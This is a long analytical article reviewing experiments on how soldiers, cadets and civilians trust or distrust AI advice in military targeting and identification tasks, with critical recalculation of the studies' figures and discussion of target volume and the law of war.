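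An internal audit meanwhile found that some language software failed to understand important Arabic slang. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system could not tell which meaning was intended. A good linguist might be able to, but the unit's personnel changes removed some of the people best able to catch the software's mistakes.

Another weakness was that senior commanders who received reports were not told whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, although analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. People who do not know that a machine produced a recommendation cannot defer to it or distrust it for that reason. In the experiment with Israeli personnel, participants could see whether a recommendation came from a machine or a person.

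### A replica system and 2,015 participants

Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI-DSS that a military has used for targeting, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), online on 2 July. The abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduced in August in *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the replica "high-fidelity" but does not name the original system.

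Participants saw simulated strike scenarios and judged target intelligence that came either from AI or from human analysts. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggested that people might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and who is accountable for its errors.

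Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

When the researchers gave participants more detail about a recommendation, the gap between the human and AI groups disappeared, according to Shereshevsky. The wording in the abstract is slightly more cautious: "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. One of Schneier's readers, who cites the paper's figures, describes these features as three points of source data shown with each scenario. The same reader reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more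 strikes. This is second-hand, but it fits the abstract's statement that trust varied with individual predispositions. If the reader is right, a unit's approval rate could rise after an attack like that of 7 October without any change in its trust in software.

Shereshevsky and the abstract give the direction of these effects but not their size. Approval rates of 70 per cent for human intelligence and 66 per cent for AI would count as aversion, and so would rates of 70 and 40. An army could probably ignore the smaller gap, but the larger one would mean that its analysts were discarding much of the output of a system it had paid for.

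### Why soldiers might trust an officer more

Shereshevsky's explanation is that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are as high as they are in a strike. The effect of collateral damage fits this explanation, because the number of civilians at risk should have mattered less if the participants had simply disliked computers.

Responsibility may also play a part. The person who approves a strike is more exposed to blame when the target comes from software, because an officer who vouched for it would share the blame if it turned out to be a family home. The researchers designed the project after the press reports from Gaza, which their description mentions, so participants may also have had reasons to be wary of AI in particular. Someone who had read about a 10 per cent error rate could reasonably want more evidence before acting on a score.

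Some of the "aversion" may have been justified. If human officers were more reliable than the software, preferring them would be sensible, and closing the gap would be a step towards over-reliance on the software. Researchers would need to know how often each source was right to judge whether the preference was a mistake.

The result on explanations is the most useful one for people who design screens or courses. An analyst who sees only a score of 87 has nothing to dispute, but one who sees "shares a group chat with a militant, moved house twice" can question those two weak reasons. An explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive, because the analyst sees only the reasons that the software displays, and all of them may come from one old database entry. It would help to know whether the participants who saw more detail also became better at rejecting weak cases.

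### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment compared deference to software with deference to people. It would therefore find no automation bias in an officer who approved 95 per cent of targets from either source without checking any. The comparison could miss the main complaint about Gaza, which is that people barely checked targets, rather than that they trusted machines more than colleagues.

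The abstract and Shereshevsky's essay also don't mention any wrong targets planted among the right ones, so the results are little help in judging whether people would catch an error. In a hypothetical example, two groups each review 100 targets, 10 of them wrong. The group with human intelligence approves 70 targets, 66 right and 4 wrong. The group with AI approves 60, 51 right and 9 wrong. Judged by approvals alone, the second group would seem averse to AI, although it approved more than twice as many wrong targets. The participants may have behaved nothing like this, but approval rates alone cannot rule it out.

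The experiment's conditions also differed from those of war. Participants may have approved strikes more readily than they would in war because the strikes were simulated and no one would die. But they could also refuse a strike without consequences, whereas an analyst in a target centre may have to explain a refusal to a superior who wants the list finished, while colleagues at the next desk approve theirs. Neither summary of the study describes a deadline, a long queue or pressure from a superior. Participants also knew that researchers would study their answers, which tends to make people careful.

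Aversion may also fade with habitual use. The American artillery targeter in Katrina Manson's book distrusted Maven Smart System at first but later found himself clicking "accept" repeatedly. Unless respondents already use the system every day, a survey records their attitudes near the start of that process.

The recommendation is also on the screen before the experiment begins. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander. A sceptical participant can reject the building that the software highlighted, but cannot tell from scepticism alone which building it left out.

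The study is still important. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias in targeting without evidence, and his team's result counts strongly against the idea that soldiers naturally obey a machine. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Other experiments don't support a simple rule either. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that AI input made no detectable difference in simulated shooting decisions.

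The experiment makes it less likely that a psychological tendency to trust AI too much explains the 20-second checks reported from Gaza. If Israeli personnel start out wary of AI, especially when many civilians are at risk, something else must have led some of them to approve such strikes so quickly. Orders, relaxed rules and the pace of the campaign are the obvious candidates. A force that wanted to prevent a repeat would then do better to set a minimum standard for each review, and protect analysts who enforce it, than to warn them against trusting AI.

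### When the targets are lawful

Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets may be a more serious danger than operators' bias. He developed this argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and he says it rests on theory rather than data.

International humanitarian law, the law of war, doesn't oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find more targets. Software removes the limit on finding targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. If each lawful strike killed one civilian on average, the AI system could lead to more than 18,000 civilian deaths in a year instead of 100, even if no analyst made a mistake.

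Two people told the Post that the Israeli military's target bank ran low after the first bombardment of Gaza, and that Gospel quickly refilled it, which let the campaign continue without a pause. Without the software, the military would have had to slow down, reuse old targets or lower its standards further.

It might well have chosen to lower them. Shereshevsky himself calls it an open question whether a state fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems. People can find grounds for striking a building without an algorithm. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that something of Hamas could be found in every building, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target would find a way.

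Supporters of the technology, such as Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argue that finding and destroying an enemy's capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. This could hold against an enemy with a fixed number of launchers, but it is less convincing when the targets include thousands of junior members of an organisation that can recruit more. The war in Gaza was in its fourteenth month when the Post published Misztal's remark.

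Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule on proportionality, which bans civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law could presume that a strike assisted by an AI-DSS is illegal if the expected harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that somebody would have to define "high-value" and that a defender might hide more of its forces among civilians to exploit the limit. An army might also claim that software played no part in choosing a target, which would be hard to disprove if reports don't record the target's source.

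People who fear rubber-stamping can fairly reply that Shereshevsky's argument concerns lawful targets, but someone has to establish that a target is lawful, and this checking disappears as the number of targets grows. At Lavender's reported error rate, if the system marked 50 people a day, 5 would be marked wrongly. High volume also leads people with no bias towards machines to approve targets carelessly, because they have less time for each one. On this view, bias and volume are parts of one problem, and a survey that gives participants time to think measures the wrong thing. Shereshevsky calls accuracy and misclassification critically important but leaves them outside his argument.

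The two worries need different remedies, though the reply is right about the link. An army with ten times as many well-trained analysts could check every target properly and would stop many of the wrong strikes, but it would also approve far more lawful ones. Someone worried about rubber-stamping would welcome the larger staff, while Shereshevsky and Shany would still want a limit on what it could approve.

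## West Point cadets and the public: an aircraft-identification experiment

The Israeli experiment recorded how often soldiers approved a strike, which is weak evidence of whether they would have caught a wrong target. To test that, researchers have to give people some advice that the researchers know is wrong. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn did this with about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. With a third researcher, they later repeated the test on cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. Their training may be the reason, but the two groups also differed in several other ways that could explain the gap.

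### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could tell by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

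Participants first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They could still make out all three features in the first five rounds, but one feature could be missing entirely in the last five.

After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their answer. Of the nine versions of a round, four included correct advice, four included wrong advice, and one included neither advice nor a chance to change the answer.

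This order probably reduces over-reliance, because someone who has already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it. In Maven Smart System, by contrast, the yellow box appears on the truck before the analyst has formed an opinion. An armed force could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the analyst has made a judgement, which would add a few seconds per image.

The adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the one described as still in testing. Participants had little chance of discovering this in ten rounds.

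### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience of using or programming software. Their statistical model estimates that people with the lowest score changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaks at 25 per cent for a middling score and falls to 16 per cent for the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. They interpret the pattern to mean that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

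This result is uncomfortable for course planners because a one-hour introduction might move staff from wariness to overconfidence, though the curve shows only how often people changed their answers, and some of those changes were improvements. If a beginner changed 24 answers in 100 and an expert changed 16, and half of each person's changes were for the better, the expert would change fewer answers but be no better at telling good advice from bad.

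An appendix to the study has better evidence on that point. Among people who had done badly when practising, the researchers looked at answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The share changed from wrong to right rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. In that group, at least, people who knew more about AI seem to have used the advice more wisely.

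The high end of the curve is also based on very few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Nobody scored above 0.9. The model's coefficients give the 16 per cent figure only at a score of 1. At 0.9 they give roughly 19 per cent, which is only slightly below the rate for people with no background. The rise from beginner to middling is therefore better supported than the full fall that follows.

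Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. Accepting advice from a tested system is reasonable for someone who is guessing, and many of these changes may therefore not have been bias.

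### What West Point teaches

The follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, began with two opposite predictions. Officers might rely on AI too much because they expect to fight at high speed and lack technical knowledge, or their education might make them more careful than civilians.

West Point teaches every cadet about AI, including those who study English or politics. The academy says cadets progress from basic concepts to applied work, and that all of them learn to work with AI tools responsibly and think critically. Its theme for the 2024-25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Cadets also go through basic military training and take courses in warfighting. The academy wants them to have "justified confidence", its term for calibrated trust.

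This describes a curriculum's aims rather than what a particular cadet has practised. A cadet might gain better judgement from a seminar on leadership and machines without seeing a wrong label. The study's analysis does not measure how much AI teaching each cadet had received, or whether it included exercises with a system that made mistakes.

In May 2025 the organisers of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets to take the aircraft test. The 236 who completed it earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

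The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group. Fourteen per cent of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, and their average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the comparison group. They were also more enthusiastic about AI and more worried about it. The study reports net agreement, the share who agree with a statement minus the share who disagree. Net agreement that AI is dangerous was 36 points among the cadets and 16 among the public. Net agreement that AI is generally more accurate than humans was minus 7 among the cadets and plus 27 among the public.

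Cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference to the cadets, unlike the Israeli personnel, who favoured human sources. In the study's descriptive statistics, overall switching was 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, about double the rates in its main text. The figures probably use different denominators, but cadets switched less often than the public in both sets.

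Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because the well-tested adviser was no more accurate. In a headquarters, the value of this habit depends on whether the tests covered the current software version and local conditions.

### Counting the trials again

The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. They report that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, in 3.9 per cent of trials compared with 9.0 per cent. They also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public, in 44.4 per cent of trials compared with 45.1 per cent, and they call this rejection algorithm aversion.

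The percentages depend on what counts as a trial. The study reports 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round had AI advice, so they should have played about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The same calculation for the public gives 1,560. These estimates are close to the reported totals, so the totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice.

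That is a problem because people can reject advice only if it contradicts their first answer. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of those answers, however skilled the person is. Counting only disagreements would have left about 260 trials for cadets and 800 for the public.

Recalculating the rates at which participants followed wrong advice gives nearly the same results as the study's own estimates. If half the advice was wrong, cadets received wrong advice in about 258 rounds and followed it in 20 of them, or 7.8 per cent. The public received it in about 796 rounds and followed it in 143, or 18.0 per cent. The study's estimates, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The adjusted figures are better to quote because their denominator includes only rounds in which the advice was wrong.

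The aversion result changes much more. Cadets supposedly rejected correct advice 229 times, which would be 89 per cent of the 258 rounds in which they received it. For the public it would be 90 per cent. These rates seem implausibly high. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, including many who kept it because the adviser had just agreed with them.

A rough correction is possible if first answers were as accurate as those in practice, when cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the comparison group 52 per cent.

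| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with correct advice, if half was correct | 258 | 796 |
| First answer kept, reported as aversion | 229 | 718 |
| First answer changed to the correct one | 29 | 78 |
| First answers that were wrong, at practice accuracy | 59 | 382 |
| Wrong answers kept despite correct advice | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

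On these assumptions the cadets were much less averse than the public, as the researchers had predicted but thought they had failed to find. But the estimate is sensitive to the assumptions. The cadets may have done worse under time pressure than in practice, and if only 60 per cent of their first answers were right, the estimate for them would be 72 per cent instead of 51. The random split between right and wrong advice could also have been slightly uneven. The similar aversion rates in the study are therefore poor evidence that the two groups were equally averse, but the table does not prove that the cadets were less averse. The researchers could settle the question from their own data by counting only the rounds in which the adviser and the participant disagreed.

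Even with that correction, the figure might include people who were confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the system. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

The apparent coding affects the wrong-advice rounds too. A cadet who misidentified a friendly aircraft, got the same wrong answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected bad advice. At practice accuracy, this would have happened in about 59 of the 258 rounds. Cadets changed a correct answer to a wrong one after bad advice in another 20 rounds (7.8 per cent), so their final answer would have been wrong in about 79 rounds, or 31 per cent. The higher figure would matter more to a commander, because a friendly pilot is in the same danger whether the operator made the mistake before or after seeing the AI's advice.

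### Whether training explains the gap

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as proof that training works, but the researchers write that they cannot definitively prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole.

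West Point selects its cadets, and they choose a career in which telling friend from enemy matters, so attendance is not randomly assigned. Even before their first lesson on AI, cadets may study an aircraft's tail more carefully than members of the public filling in an online survey.

The practice scores suggest a difference of this kind. The public scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing, even though the images were untimed and feedback was immediate. Some people may have found the task hard, and others may have clicked through it. A person who clicks at random starts with the right answer half the time and then changes it half the time, and so appears to follow wrong advice in 25 per cent of the rounds where it is offered. If a fifth of the public did this and the rest behaved like the cadets, the public's rate would be about 11 per cent instead of 8. Random clicking, rather than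 trust in the machine, would then account for a third of the gap.

The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained. This is evidence against skill being the whole explanation. However, five aircraft are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of its effect. Skill can also have two opposing effects. Skilled people more often start with a right answer, which wrong advice can lead them to abandon, but they are also harder to persuade. If these effects cancel out, practice scores will appear to have no effect even though skill matters.

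Knowledge of AI is an even less convincing explanation. Once the researchers separated cadets from civilians, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. If learning facts about AI had protected the cadets, the better-informed people in each group should have made fewer of these mistakes. West Point may instead have taught something the index does not measure, such as the habit of checking before acting. A straight-line adjustment could also miss a pattern that rises and then falls, like the curve in the first study.

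It is unclear where the cadets belong on that curve. The researchers place them beyond the beginners, further towards good calibration. In the raw data from the first study, switching peaked at a background score of roughly 0.22, so the cadets, who averaged 0.41, would be past the peak. But in the adjusted model the peak is at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet almost exactly where people rely on AI most. The second study also gave the quiz more weight, so the two studies' scores are not strictly comparable.

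The three years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and by May 2025 many students had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. The researchers reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful for university students under 26, who are probably among the people whose experience of AI changed most. A new survey of civilian students would show whether the public's rate had fallen, and it would cost much less than changing a curriculum because of the old one.

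The comparison group also came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male, whereas the cadets attended an American academy and were 72 per cent male. The researchers adjusted for sex but not for country in their main comparison.

West Point could test its AI lessons fairly easily by giving them to half of a year group in autumn and the other half in spring, and running the aircraft task in between. Both halves would have passed the same selection and basic training, so a difference in errors would be much better evidence of the lessons' effect. Researchers have already run randomised training experiments on other tasks.

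### Mistakes the test could not record

The study measured only commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Participants had to classify every aircraft before they received any advice, so they could not overlook one because the software had failed to flag it. An analyst watching hours of drone video constantly risks missing objects in this way. A cadet who is good at resisting a wrong label might still stop looking at the parts of the screen that have no labels.

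The test was also short. Cadets took a median of twelve minutes, which is not long enough for them to get bored or become used to a system that is nearly always right. The adviser was wrong half the time, which no armed force would tolerate. According to an earlier review that the West Point study cites, people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8 per cent could therefore be higher after six months with a good system.

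The cadets' result also rests on only 20 mistakes, and the margin of error puts the adjusted rate between 4.4 and 12.1 per cent. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people in mid-career. That would help, since the staff who approve targets usually left the academy many years ago.

### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran two survey experiments about AI among older officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Most had served for many years. Neither sample represents the US military as a whole.

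*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the first experiment. Officers read about AI used either on the battlefield or for strategy, under either human or machine oversight, and rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. A baseline group read a version with none of these details. Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8 per cent lower for strategic AI overseen by machines and 10.5 per cent lower for strategic AI overseen by humans, a category that includes decision-support systems.

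Trust and support did not always match. Support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, and officers supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that goes against their own preferences. They may also expect the technology to find and strike targets faster than an enemy can. A commander introducing an AI-DSS therefore cannot assume that officers who support the system will believe what it displays.

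Officers with more education trusted AI less. This resembles the downward part of the knowledge curve, but education in general is not the same as knowledge of AI.

The second experiment tested what raises or lowers trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that each officer rated nine invented cases set in a large war, with details such as the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy varied at random. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.11 higher when the AI had maximum rather than moderate precision. Officers also trusted it more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control and international rules applied.

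These preferences are sensible, and calibrated trust would require the one for precision. But the cases told officers how precise the system was, how many civilians died and how much it helped the mission. An officer looking at a nomination has to decide before knowing any of this. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, yet his respondents only had to rate it. He also notes that trust in AI can be partly a performance, shaped by what leaders and colleagues expect. At a war college, cautious approval of precise, supervised and lawful AI is probably the answer everyone expects.

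The aircraft experiment shows that people's answers to questions about AI may be a poor guide to their behaviour. On a trust score built from seven such questions, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Views of AI also did not predict which individuals would follow wrong advice.

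## Shoot or hold fire: experiments with simulated AI advice

The West Point cadets only had to identify an aircraft, but two other research teams asked people to decide whether to kill someone in a simulation. Their results were nearly opposite. Australian cadets were about as accurate when an AI label on the screen was wrong as when it was right. American students and online volunteers changed their answer more than half the time when a robot contradicted them, although its advice was random. Military training is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the Australians could see the person they were judging, while the Americans relied on memory.

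### Rifles, cameras and labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that a team at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon from 500 metres away. In a video of about 20 seconds, a stranger came into view and produced an object. The cadet was supposed to click the mouse to shoot if it was a rifle or a gun, and hold fire if it was a camera or a phone. Four of the 81 reported combat experience, ten had operated a remote weapon, and 68 had played shooting games.

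The team made 24 clips and showed each cadet 12. They varied the object, the stranger's clothing or sex, and the label on the screen. The labels imitated the output of Athena AI, a commercial system that recognises objects in video. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none.

In August, with 54 cadets, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so in September they darkened and blurred it and tested 27 new cadets. The labels again made no significant difference.

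| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper's caption assigns these figures to one of its two sets of clips, but they average out to the accuracy it gives for both sets together, so they probably cover all the clips.)

The experiment included so few decisions that it could have missed a fairly large effect. Each percentage is based on about 216 decisions in the clear round and 108 in the blurred one. A rough calculation puts the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong labels at plus or minus 8 percentage points for clear video and 12 for blurred. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time, and the clear round would have had only an even chance of detecting a drop in accuracy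 of that size.

### Who the cadets shot

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call the scenarios generally straightforward, but most of the cadets misjudged one object, a camera with an unusual shape. When a stranger in military clothing held the camera and the label was wrong, the researchers estimate from their model that cadets correctly held fire 32 per cent of the time in clear video and 20 per cent in blurred video. When the stranger held a rifle in the same conditions, the estimates for correctly shooting were 94 per cent in clear video and 87 per cent in blurred video.

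The researchers also conclude that the cadets hesitated to pull the trigger, but their numbers suggest the opposite. They report accuracies in the clear round of 96 per cent for holding fire and 69 per cent for shooting, and treat these as the success rates in clips where each action was right. About half the clips called for shooting, so overall accuracy would then be about 82 per cent, not the 77.6 per cent they report. The numbers fit if 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire were right and 69 per cent of shots were right. In that case the cadets shot in about two-thirds of the clips, and nearly a third of their shots were at someone holding a camera or a phone.

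Correct labels could have helped most in the camera clips, but the model estimates one average effect of labels across the camera and rifle clips, and there was little room to improve in the rifle clips. The researchers could calculate from their data how often cadets shot the person with the camera when the label was correct. That figure would be better evidence of the software's value than the average is.

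The cadets overwhelmingly felt they had decided correctly, even when they had not, so they had little reason to consult a label. But they did notice the labels. They reported a negative effect on the decision in 45 per cent of responses to wrong labels in blurred video and 34 per cent in clear video. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after they first spotted a mistake.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the briefing may have added to the distrust by warning cadets that labels could be wrong. They conclude that people may also rely on AI too little, and that both those who have hopes for such software and those who fear it assume an influence it may not have. Their 2023 pilot study suggested some influence, but the larger experiments did not confirm it.

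But ignoring these labels was not a mistake, because half of them were wrong, which made them no better than a coin toss for telling an armed person from an unarmed one. The cadets would have been relying on the software too little only if it had been accurate. The researchers suggest 80 per cent accuracy for future experiments, which would make it possible to tell aversion to the software from sound judgement.

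### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments framed as drone missions. Participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed with them half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of whether they were right. Participants answered again and finally chose whether to fire a missile, without being told whether they had been right.

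| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answer reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answer kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The missile decisions followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants acted against their own first identification in 62 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online.

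The drop in accuracy applies only to the rounds when the robot disagreed. UC Merced's *Study*, a press release from the researchers' university, states that final choices were right about half the time, compared with 70 per cent for first choices. Across all rounds, final accuracy was probably closer to 63 per cent for the students and 53 per cent for the online group, because participants kept nearly all their answers when the robot agreed.

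The 41.3 per cent is also oddly low. If people reversed 67.3 per cent of their answers regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would fall from 65 per cent to about 45. Holbrook and colleagues found that people reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones, which should keep accuracy above 45 per cent. The figure may be low because first answers were unusually accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed, but the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its exact size.

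People's confidence in their answers also changed with the robot's advice. On a scale from 0 to 100, it rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed, although random agreement carries no information. It fell by 8 or 9 points when the robot disagreed and people kept their answer. Those who changed their answer had initially been less confident, at about 49 points, compared with 66 for those who kept it.

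People also changed their answers when the machine had no humanlike body. Online, they reversed 65 per cent of their answers when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, only about 3 percentage points fewer than with the humanoid robot. The result is therefore more relevant to an AI-DSS, which usually has no face.

Participants had some reason to reverse their answers when the robot disagreed. When two independent sources disagree on a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to go with the more accurate one. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and given that belief they were right to switch. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better with no evidence of how well it performed, even though it had told them it could be wrong. Had it been right 90 per cent of the time, switching to its answer would have improved their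 accuracy.

Participants were also less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Bad advice could therefore lead them to withhold a strike more easily than to carry one out. The researchers think this may also hold in real decisions, though a simulation is weak evidence for that.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

The Canberra cadets could see the label while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Other experiments have directly tested the effect of this order.

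Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers in China to judge a classroom problem either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, judging first nearly doubled the odds of a right answer and cut the odds of copying the recommendation in full by 60 per cent. When it was good, those who judged first did slightly worse. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real disadvantage.

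A visual task shows the drawback more clearly. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In one experiment, 80 participants saw the advice immediately in half the trials and had to request it in the other half, which they did about a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy barely changed, because participants benefited less from the AI when it was right if they had to request its advice. They did somewhat better when it was wrong, but that difference was not significant.

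Holbrook's participants answered before the robot gave its advice, so if judging first protects people, they should have been more resistant than the Canberra cadets. They were far more deferential, which means something else must have outweighed any protection. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. But their own participants deferred despite answering first, and Kokje and colleagues found no overall gain from advice on request. Hiding a label until the analyst has made a judgement may therefore give an armed force some protection, but not if the analyst has little to base that judgement on.

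### What participants could check

The cadets could compare the label with the object on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. This difference is probably the biggest reason for the contrast.

People's confidence in their own answers partly explains whether they follow an AI's advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which 27 people had given an answer that differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. People are more confident when they have clear video than when they rely on a fading memory, but their confidence can be misplaced, as it was for the cadets who shot the person with the camera.

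People who can check the advice can also learn how reliable the adviser is. A cadet who sees a phone labelled as a gun can discount the software's next label. Holbrook's participants could not tell when the robot was wrong, so after twelve rounds they knew no more about its accuracy than they had at the start.

In a targeting staff, an analyst who can replay the drone video is in roughly the cadets' position. A board member who has only the target folder has even less to go on than Holbrook's participants, who saw the image once. If these findings apply to targeting staffs, over-reliance may be worse further up the chain. Attaching the video to the folder would take little effort and give the board something to check.

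### Cadets, students and the price of a mistake

Military training might make participants more resistant to advice, and the West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* did follow wrong advice less often than civilians. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that being a cadet offers limited protection when there is nothing to check the advice against. In that study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises, then faced an invented dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice.

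After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 participants changed their answer. The robot and human advisers had almost the same influence (49 and 48 per cent). The adviser then recommended the opposite option, which protected civilians but led to more deaths in total, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

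This is a military sample, but the study does not replicate Holbrook's task. A moral dilemma has no correct answer, so changing one's mind is not an error. The study also had no control group that answered again without advice, and some people change their answer just because they are asked twice. Still, the cadets changed their answers in both directions in response to the same adviser, which had given them no new facts.

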